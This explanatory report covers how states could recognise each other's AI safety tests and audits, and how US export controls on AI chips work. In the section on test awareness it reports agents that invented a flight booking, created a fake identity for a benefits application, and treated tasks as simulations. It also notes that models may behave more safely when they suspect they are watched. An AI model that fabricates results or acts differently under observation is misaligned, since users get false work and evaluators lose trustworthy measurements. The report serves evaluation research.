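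Faults in the test environment, rather than the models, caused some failures. Signs of such faults appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one exercise named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another exercise, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A stronger model might have worked around such faults, but an institute with a better-configured computer could have reported a higher score for the same model.

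### Singapore and South Korea repeat each other's tests

The 2025 exercises provide less evidence about agreement between institutes than their size suggests, because members divided up much of the work. In the fraud and leaks strand, Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, so the results show whether graders agree about an agent's behaviour, but not whether a second institute would have seen the same behaviour.

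The Singaporean and South Korean institutes studied this question in a joint project published in June 2026. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three models on twelve ordinary office tasks, six designed by each institute. In one task, an agent had to schedule a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mentioned that the agent's company was thinking of suing the other, which the agent had to keep out of the email to outsiders. Both institutes used the same models, tasks, grading criteria and AI grader, but each built its own software to run the tests.

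The table shows how often each agent did everything correctly and safely.

| Tasks and agent | Singapore's result (%) | South Korea's result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, Model A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore's tasks, Model B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore's tasks, Model C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| South Korea's tasks, Model A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| South Korea's tasks, Model B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| South Korea's tasks, Model C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

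In five of the six pairs, the two institutes' figures are within five points of each other. Each figure is based on about 60 runs, so chance could produce gaps of that size. The 23-point gap for Model B is much harder to explain by chance. Both institutes found that the agent handled the data safely in nearly every run (100% in Singapore and 98.3% in South Korea), so the gap came almost entirely from their results on whether it completed the work correctly.

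Baek and colleagues do not identify the cause of the large gap, but the two setups differed in several ways. In both setups, another AI model played the human user. In Singapore it talked to the agent directly, while in South Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask it anything. Singapore mostly used imitations of services such as email, while South Korea connected to some live ones. The simulated user could also spoil a run. In one flight-booking run, it gave the agent an invented confirmation number, and the agent carried on as if the booking were real.

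The counting rules explain some of the smaller differences. Singapore's software stopped 17 of its 180 runs on South Korea's tasks because they had gone on too long, and the institutes left those runs out of the percentages. If the institutes had counted those runs as failures, Singapore's figures would have been 20.0, 33.3 and 16.7 percent, all within two percentage points of South Korea's. One sentence in a recognition agreement could specify how to count such runs.

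The study also suggests that grading can become much more consistent. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the AI grader on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in South Korea. The grader answered concrete questions, such as whether an email contained a particular password, instead of deciding whether the agent had been "safe". The tasks and graders differed from those used in 2025, so the improvement may have other causes too.

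Some disagreements remained even with such criteria. In one run, an agent had to summarise a list of software problems and leave out sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The AI grader gave it credit for protecting the data. The human reviewer said the run had not tested this, because the agent had never seen the data. An institute that follows the AI grader's reasoning would give good safety marks to agents that fail early.

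### Who is able to repeat a test?

A state can check a partner's result only if it can run the test itself, and not every member of the network has run one. Adan and colleagues used public records to code each institute's role in the three exercises. Singapore and Britain helped lead all three, while the United States and Japan each helped lead one. The leading institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools each time. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so only in the third.

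Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the exercises. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the framework for grading them. Kenya could see the results, but there is no record that it could have repeated or continued the test afterwards. Kiswahili, the language Kenya's staff were best placed to check, was also among the languages in which automated grading was least reliable.

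Canada's case shows that national wealth does not fully explain who runs the tests. The records may be incomplete, and they do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had no alternative. Even so, under a recognition agreement between Singapore and Kenya on these terms, Kenya would mostly be accepting Singapore's results. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

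### What the network has agreed on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document is advice for independent testers who use existing tests that a computer can grade. It does not oblige any government to accept a result.

Under the guidance, testers should decide what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark. They should all grade answers in the same way, but they can prompt a model differently depending on their purpose. If states require two institutes to use the same prompt, the scores will probably be close, but both may be too low if the prompt suits the model badly. If states let each institute look for the best prompt, the scores may be closer to the model's real ability but differ, as in 2024. For dangerous abilities,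 it would make sense to require a minimum effort from both institutes and act on the higher score.

If testers keep adjusting a prompt on the same questions they later use for the reported score, the prompt may also work on those questions but fail on others. The guidance therefore recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, roughly 70% to 80% of the total for improving the prompt, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. These shares are only a starting point, but two institutes that divide the questions differently will base their final scores on different questions.

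Much of the other advice is about records. Testers should keep the model's full answers, the grader's reasoning, the settings and the exact version of their code. They should also record which company hosted the model, because companies sometimes store a model's numbers less precisely to save money. This can weaken the model, so two institutes may be testing different versions under the same name. Testers can also compare their first results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

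According to AISI, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold dangerous biological or cyber test questions. Publishing them could help an attacker, and developers might train their models on them. Without confidential access to these questions, a partner government would have to trust a score from a test it had not seen.

The guidance leaves out most of what a government would want from a foreign test of a frontier model:

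- It does not cover agents in depth and refers readers to other documents. AISI says that agents will get particular attention in the network's next guidance.
- It excludes tests of safeguards, in which testers try to get past a model's protections.
- Propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, are also outside its scope.
- It does not cover human uplift studies, which measure whether a model helps people do something better than they could with, for example, an internet search.
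- It says nothing about how to interpret results, so two states could agree on a score of 82.7 and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

The network's guidance covers the tests that are easiest to standardise. Some of the most important AI tests have no common method yet, unlike the OECD's chemical safety studies.

### When a model notices the test

Matching results can still mislead governments if the model behaves differently outside the test. Agents sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being tested. In the 2025 exercise, one agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, then described the task as a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English.

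Such remarks still appeared in 2026, after Singapore and South Korea had worked hard to make their tests realistic. They were rare and came up in only one of the twelve tasks, booking a flight. When the website rejected a card, one agent said the site looked like a demonstration and searched for a test payment button. Another could not open the booking site and decided to invent the reservation "since this is a demo/test environment". It then planned to add the invented flights to the user's calendar.

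These agents became careless because they thought nothing was real, which would make a model look worse than it is. A model could also behave more carefully because it suspects it is being watched, which would make it look safer than it is. Since the effect can go either way, states cannot correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to the score.

Counting such remarks will miss some cases. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, and that researchers do not yet know how to measure this well. It advises testers to report any awareness of being tested that appears in a model's output and to discuss how that awareness may have affected the result.

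This is a particular problem for recognising each other's audits, because a second test normally gives some protection against mistakes in the first. If a model detects that it is being tested both times, both institutes may reach the same wrong result. Different test environments give better protection than copies of the same one, since a model may detect one and not the other, but they also make the scores harder to compare. States could use a shared setup to check each other's work and a separate, more realistic one to look for changes in behaviour. Realistic tests have their own risks. Some agents in the 2026 study could post in a real Slack workspace, where users could read the messages.

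### What two states must settle in advance

Two states that want comparable results would need to agree on these points before either of them starts testing:

- The exact model, including its version, the company that runs it and whether its safeguards are on.
- The question the test should answer. A test of the most a model can do needs different prompts from a test of its everyday behaviour, and a test of the model alone may say little about a finished product with filters and tools.
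- The tasks, languages and test environment. Someone should check that every task can be solved, and both states need the same rule for discarding faulty ones.
- The minimum effort on elicitation, which questions testers may use to improve their prompts, and which score counts if one institute gets more out of the model.
- Temperature and related settings, the available tools, the token limit and how to count a run that reaches a limit.
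- The number of attempts at each task, and whether to report the average or count any success.
- The grading criteria and the AI grader, with human checks in every language covered. The rules should also say what happens when an agent never reaches the risky part of a task.
- Which signs of test awareness to look for, and when they make a result unusable.
- Access to the full records, including a confidential route for dangerous questions, and the right and means to repeat part of the test.
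- How far apart two results may be before the institutes must investigate together, and which result applies in the meantime.

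## What could one state accept from another's AI audit?

A state could accept a foreign auditor's results as information, rely on the underlying test data, let the auditor check compliance with the state's own rules, or treat the auditor's verdict as final. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws automatically recognises a foreign audit of a frontier model, though a few could allow one to be recognised.

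### Four grades of recognition

Sharing results is the weakest form of acceptance. One government sends another its audit report, and the recipient decides what to do with it. The recipient gives up almost nothing, since it can still run every test itself. It needs to know which version of the model the auditor examined, when, and what question the tests were meant to answer. Most of the burden falls on the sender, which has to reveal something about its methods and the company. Sharing can still influence decisions, because officials with a reassuring report may find it hard to justify paying for a second test.

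A state that accepts test data agrees not to repeat a competent foreign test, but still decides for itself what the results mean. Governments already treat chemical safety studies this way. By not repeating the test, the state loses a chance to catch the first tester's mistakes. It therefore needs the full records, the means to rerun a sample of the tests, and a shared test method, because joint tests of AI models have shown that a score can depend heavily on the prompt.

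Accepting the auditor goes further, because the state also relies on the auditor's judgement. A foreign body assesses and reports whether the model or the company complies with the accepting state's own rules. The state keeps its rules but gives up control over who applies them. It needs proof that the auditor is competent and independent, access to the auditor's files, and the power to remove a bad auditor from the approved list.

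The strongest grade is accepting the verdict, where one state treats a model as acceptable because another state has found it so. The accepting state gives up its own decision about how much risk to tolerate. It therefore needs to know that the other state's rules protect people as well as its own do, and that officials there enforce them. It would also want a safeguard clause.

A state can use different grades of acceptance for different parts of an audit. It might accept a foreign auditor's verdict on whether a company guards its model files properly, but accept only the test data on biological weapons, not the verdict.

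### The EU accepts foreign auditors, but not for frontier models

The EU's AI Act already allows for foreign auditors. Under *Article 39*, a testing body outside the EU can do the work of a notified body, an organisation that an EU government has authorised to check products before they go on sale. The EU must first have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under *Recital 127*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the European Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements, which the recital links to the EU's commitments under world trade law.

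Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, such as some face-recognition systems and AI in medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Notified bodies have no role under that chapter, and the Commission supervises developers directly through the EU AI Office. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

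The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties published in July 2025, gives outside evaluators a larger role. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their riskiest models. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through it, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Evaluators don't have to be European, but they need expertise in the risk concerned and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information.

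An American evaluator can therefore produce evidence for an EU review without any treaty. A company that does not follow the Code can show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and it could include a foreign audit as evidence. In both cases the Commission can still disagree with the evaluator. The EU would need an agreement like those in Article 39, and probably a change to the Act, to make a foreign auditor's findings binding.

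### American states have the audits, but only Washington can make the treaty

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. It did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a possible shift from requiring companies to disclose what they do to requiring that someone check it.

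The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following that framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test the model or decide whether the company's danger thresholds are strict enough, so a company that promised little in its framework could pass.

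Under Section 17 of the Illinois law, a developer can comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document designated by the state's emergency management agency. The federal rules must require audits and incident reports at least as strict as the state's. The section does not mention foreign rules. A foreign auditor could still do the work, because the law requires auditors to be competent and independent but does not require them to be based in the United States. A British firm could in principle audit a company for Illinois and collect evidence for another government during the same visit.

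Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 aim to build up California's supply of AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports. A March 2026 draft of AB 1405 also banned conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

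Of these American laws, SB 813 comes closest to accepting foreign audits. Where practicable, the agency must let companies reuse audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements", provided that they also satisfy California's. The provision isn't limited to American audits. It may have little practical effect, because it is in a section mainly about how the agency designates auditors, and no developer has to undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

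Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that neither New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, nor California's main frontier law has an equivalent of the Illinois audit. A developer in New York therefore has no audit duty that a foreign report could satisfy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised and effectively a national standard.

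A foreign government could learn that standard once and apply its knowledge to most American developers. But the US Constitution bars individual states from making treaties, so the EU would have to negotiate with the federal government. The federal government does not require the audit, and the administration opposes the kind of state law it is done under.

The US contribution is a voluntary accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce it. The companies could share the resulting reports with foreign governments, but a foreign regulator would have no legal standard for judging the auditor's work.

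### Britain, China and the wider picture

Britain has no law requiring audits of frontier models, and a government update on AI in September 2026 listed no bill to introduce one. UK AISI tests models but has no power to enforce rules. Britain can therefore give other states its test results, but it has no audit requirement that a foreign audit could satisfy.

China requires developers to assess the security of many public generative AI services and file them with the authorities. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document for these assessments, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of a sample of the service's answers must be acceptable. The list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", so an American audit of hacking ability would cover little of what a Chinese official has to check. China's 2023 measures on generative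 AI encourage international cooperation but do not provide for accepting a foreign assessment.

Few countries are well prepared to recognise each other's certificates. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France and Germany. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had "relatively stable arrangements" for recognising certification, resolving disputes and enforcing decisions across borders. More of them, over 40%, had such arrangements for independent verification.

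Even the lower figure may be too high, because the indicator gives a country credit for things such as belonging to general international networks of accreditation bodies and handling complaints that cross borders. A country could score well without ever having accepted a foreign AI audit. The figure could also be too low, because the researchers used only public documents and counted an arrangement as missing if they found no evidence of it.

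A World Internet Conference report recommends that countries begin by comparing methods and testing models together, and gradually explore recognising each other's results. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led the writing with a Cambridge researcher. The report does not represent any government's position, but it shows that some Chinese institutions are willing to discuss recognition.

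### A scale for how hard the auditor looked

An auditor who reports no serious problems may have spent three weeks testing a chatbot or three years working inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can still miss |
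|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Online access to several versions of the model, company statements, some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, internal records, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
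| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring equipment or chips; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

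In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 ready for use. They thought AAL-2 could follow by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in it. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they hoped early investment might change that in 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

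The levels could help states decide how much recognition to give an audit. An AAL-1 report is worth sharing, but its auditor largely trusts the company's statements, so another state would be unwise to base a legal decision on it. AAL-2 is a more sensible minimum for accepting test data, because the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. Friendly states would need AAL-3 to accept each other's verdicts. Rivals would need more, since Brundage and colleagues say a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China may need it to verify an agreement on basic safety standards.

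A common scale would not be enough. The levels measure confidence in a finding, not the safety of the model, so an AAL-3 audit could show with great certainty that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels also don't set out what a company must do to pass. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are not yet detailed and widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. Two auditors working at AAL-2 could reach different conclusions because one put more effort into elicitation. Several of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, and might gain from wider demand for audits. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but governments should test it before writing it into an agreement.

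In IT security, governments recognise each other's certificates only at the lower levels of assurance. For AI, they may favour recognising the higher levels instead, because a foreign state has more reason to trust those audits. But those audits may also be the hardest to share, because they require the deepest access to company secrets and the accepting state would want to see some of the evidence.

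Any agreement would also need rules for when an audit expires. An audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer gives the model a new tool, loosens a filter or sends some users to a different version. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit list the conditions on which its findings depend, and that its certificate be downgraded automatically when one of them changes. The accepting state would need to learn of these changes as soon as the auditor does.

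### What Britain and the EU could divide between them

The most detailed proposal for two particular institutions comes from Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief on the EU AI Office and UK AISI. It sorts their work by how closely they should cooperate:

- Do jointly: test models already on the market, recognise each other's evaluation results, develop safety standards and exchange staff.
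- Align: decide who evaluates which systems, accredit the developers of evaluations in consistent ways, and use compatible methods to measure risk.
- Share: exchange testing tools, interpretations of results, and incident reports.
- Keep apart: run tests that depend on sensitive information or special access to a model, and set risk limits that reflect domestic priorities.

Under this division, the two institutions would accept each other's test data but not each other's verdicts. They could agree on how to measure a model's ability to help make a pathogen, while London and Brussels each decided how much of that ability to allow. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that UK AISI's tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They propose a memorandum of understanding as a starting point.

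The brief lists mutual recognition of evaluation results as an idea but does not explain how it would work. Thurnherr and colleagues consider joint work most suitable where little of the information is sensitive. But governments have most to gain from recognition where the information is sensitive, as in tests for weapons knowledge, because few institutes can run those tests.

The two institutions also differ in that the EU AI Office can investigate a developer for breaking the law and UK AISI cannot. A company may become less willing to show UK AISI an embarrassing weakness if the information could lead to an EU fine. The institutions would need to settle in advance whether the AI Office may use shared results to open an investigation. If it may not, the results would be of limited value to it as a regulator. The brief dates from March 2025, when UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI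 Office none. The AI Office has since taken part in joint tests.

### Secrets, classified tests and who pays the auditor

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, especially if a foreign government will read the report. In corporate acquisitions, a separate "clean team" may limit this risk by studying the confidential records and passing on only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI, and secure test environments in which auditors can examine a model without taking anything away. Illinois already lets developers forbid auditors to take notes or copy documents, and require them to work on the company's premises.

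Software may eventually help too. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried PySyft, a system that ran tests inside a protected area of an Nvidia chip so that each side could keep its material private. Brundage and colleagues report that such trials have so far involved only small systems that are not in commercial use.

Export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see when an audit is shared across borders. Illinois law also lets developers remove trade secrets and anything sensitive for American national security from the audit report, even from the copy they give state officials. A European regulator would have little basis for accepting an auditor whose full report it could not read. An agreement could let a few named officials read the full report in a secure room, with penalties for disclosing it.

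Some tests are classified, so a government that checks whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may be unable to show its questions even to an ally. Thurnherr and colleagues propose keeping such tests separate but aligning their less sensitive parts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the most demanding audits may need staff with security clearances and representatives of several countries. Two governments could also run their own secret tests and compare only the conclusions. They would lose the savings that recognition is meant to bring, but a disagreement would warn both that one of them had missed something.

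The auditor's independence also matters, because an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. The Illinois law bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor, and the auditor may hope to be hired again next year. Recognition between states could make this worse, because a company could look for the most lenient approved auditor in any member state and use the result in all of them.

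Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that no auditor depend heavily on one client. In other industries, dependence often becomes a concern when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit may be impractical in AI because there are so few frontier developers. They also propose that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

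They also call for a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal. To recognise each other's audits, states would need to trust each other's inspection bodies or send their own people on the inspections. Auditors must also be free from political influence, which matters when a government regards the audited company as a national asset.

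### One American model in Brussels

Suppose it is 2028 and a Californian company has hired an American auditor to check its compliance with the Illinois law. It has also paid the auditor to test how well its new model can break into computers. The model completed 12 of 40 exercises with its safety filters off and none with them on. The auditor concludes that the company has complied with the law. The company then releases the model in Europe, and the EU AI Office begins its review.

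If the EU agrees only to share results, the AI Office reads the report and uses it to plan its own work. Because the model completed 12 exercises, the office's staff decide that hacking deserves attention and run a full test. If they use better prompts and the model completes 18, they act on that figure instead. Europeans get a second check, but the company goes through much the same process twice.

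If the EU accepts test data, the AI Office studies the auditor's records and repeats five exercises to check the results. If they hold, it accepts the figure of 12 out of 40. It may still decide that the filters are too easy to get around and demand stronger ones. It must also confirm that European customers get the same model with the same filters, since otherwise the reassuring part of the result would not apply to them. The auditor may also not have tested the model in Polish or Greek.

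If the EU accepts an American auditor, that firm works from the start with a European checklist, which is longer than the American one. Brundage and colleagues found that the EU's Code of Practice fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the Californian and New York laws cover them only in part. The auditor also checks what those laws leave out and reports to the AI Office on whether the company meets the EU's requirements. European officials run their own tests only if something looks wrong, but they can inspect the auditor's files and remove the firm from their list of accepted auditors.

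If the EU accepts the verdict of the company's Illinois audit, the model stays on sale in Europe without the AI Office applying a European checklist or running any tests. If the auditor missed a weakness, European officials may learn of it only after an attack, when they can invoke a safeguard clause. Under the present Illinois law, the auditor would have confirmed only that the company had met the state's requirements and followed a framework it wrote itself, so the EU would in effect be letting the company decide how much risk Europeans should accept.

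## How do export controls on AI chips work?

Governments control exports of AI chips by listing the chips by performance, deciding which countries, companies and uses need a licence, and approving or refusing each application. The United States has the most detailed system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also regulates many chips that never enter the country, so companies in Taiwan, Malaysia or Germany often have to follow American rules as well as their own countries' rules.

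### From the list to the licence

Suppose a Singaporean company orders 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for a data centre in Malaysia. Whoever ships them must go through these steps:

1. Find the product on the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them.
2. Compare the chip with the performance thresholds in the entry. The H200 is well above them.
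3. Check the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Malaysia is not, but most shipments there have needed a licence since November 2026.
4. Check who will use the chips and for what. Military uses can trigger a licence requirement, and so can a buyer on the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign companies and institutes.
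5. Apply for the licence. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits.
6. Keep records and obey the licence conditions after delivery. American officials can ask to see the chips in place. A wilful violation can bring twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

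If the Singaporean company had a Chinese parent, the order would need a licence in any country. After exporters asked whether this rule still applied, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it has been in force since November 2023.

### Measuring the H20 and the H200

The thresholds depend mainly on total processing performance, or TPP:

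TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles it because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The operations per second advertised on a data sheet therefore need no doubling, and anyone can calculate TPP by multiplying that figure, in trillions, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is usually the same for both. If the results differ, the highest counts.

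Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It stops a designer from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If it is cut in half, each half has a TPP of only 2,400, but the density is still 6. The area excludes silicon made with older, flat transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding this cheap material.

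BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the thresholds for data-centre chips:

- Entry 3A090.a covers a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a TPP of 1,600 or more if the density is at least 5.92.
- Entry 3A090.b covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 if the density is between 1.6 and 5.92. It also covers a TPP of 1,600 or more if the density is between 3.2 and 5.92.

Sellers of the slower chips in 3A090.b can sometimes export them after notifying BIS, without a full licence.

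The table applies these formulas to Nvidia's published specifications. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip many of the zeros, but the American formula does not use these higher figures.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 |
| Chip area (square millimetres) | 814 | 814 |
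| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 |

The H200 has more than three times the TPP that triggers a licence requirement. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule and kept it just outside every category. Its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and its density is 9% below the 3.2 limit.

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence anyway, because of its memory speed and its connections to other chips, which TPP doesn't measure. When an AI model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so the H20's fast memory makes it better at running finished models than one would expect from its TPP, although it is weak at training new ones. In July the US decided to allow sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in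 China in return for licences. A published threshold therefore doesn't determine on its own whether a sale can go ahead, because BIS can add a requirement for one product by letter and the president can bargain over the licence.

### How the United States reaches chips made abroad

Many of Nvidia's chips go straight from Asia to their buyers without entering the United States. American law still applies to them through a foreign direct product rule, issued by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under such a rule, a chip made abroad needs an American licence if it is the product of certain American software or technology, or of a factory with important equipment derived from them, and if it is going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. All of BIS's foreign direct product rules combine a product scope and a destination scope in this way. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the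 government never enforced, is one example.

Nearly every advanced chip meets the product test, because engineers design chips with American software and factories make them with American machines. A controlled chip stays under American rules even after a Taiwanese or Mexican company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

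American rules also usually cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for some destinations and zero for some chipmaking machines.

This reach gives the United States far more control than its share of manufacturing alone would. That reach depends on foreign companies continuing to need American tools, and on governments such as Taiwan's tolerating American rules for goods that leave their ports. The controls would not cover a chip that China designs and makes with its own software and machines.

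### From the 2022 controls to H200 licences

The controls began in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to monitor its citizens. The original threshold combined a chip's processing performance with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the chips they replaced but had much the same processing power.

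In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to control and began using performance density. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and brought more foreign-made goods under its rules, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

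President Trump then loosened the limits on sales to China itself. On 8 December 2025 he announced that the United States would allow H200 sales, and on 13 January 2026 BIS revised its licence review policy to match (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Exporters still need a licence to sell the H200 to China, but officials now review applications case by case instead of refusing them by default.

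BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this easier review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies on both counts. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The exporter must also meet these conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States in January 2026, and exports to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
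- China receives at most half as much computing power from that model as American customers have received. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s in the United States, it can send up to 500,000 to China.
- The buyer is not a military user and has procedures to keep military users from connecting remotely. The exporter gives BIS a list of the Chinese and certain other customers who will rent the chips.
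- An independent American laboratory checks the chips' specifications on American soil before they leave. It may test a sample from each batch.

Because of the testing requirement, a chip made in Taiwan must travel to the United States before it can go to China. The easier review applies only to shipments from the United States, and it excludes Chinese companies' sites outside China, so under the January rule a company could get H200s for Shenzhen more easily than for its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. This makes more sense as a way to control and count every chip that China receives than as a way to keep computing power out of China. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips the day after the announcement, so the government can also collect money as they pass through the United States.

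BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The rule gives officials discretion over each one, so the number of chips that reach China depends on their decisions and on whether Chinese companies want to buy on these terms.

### The November 2026 rule

By then, Chinese companies were using advanced chips without importing them. They rented time on chips in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had long advised cloud companies that selling computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

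The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

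#### Licences for five more countries

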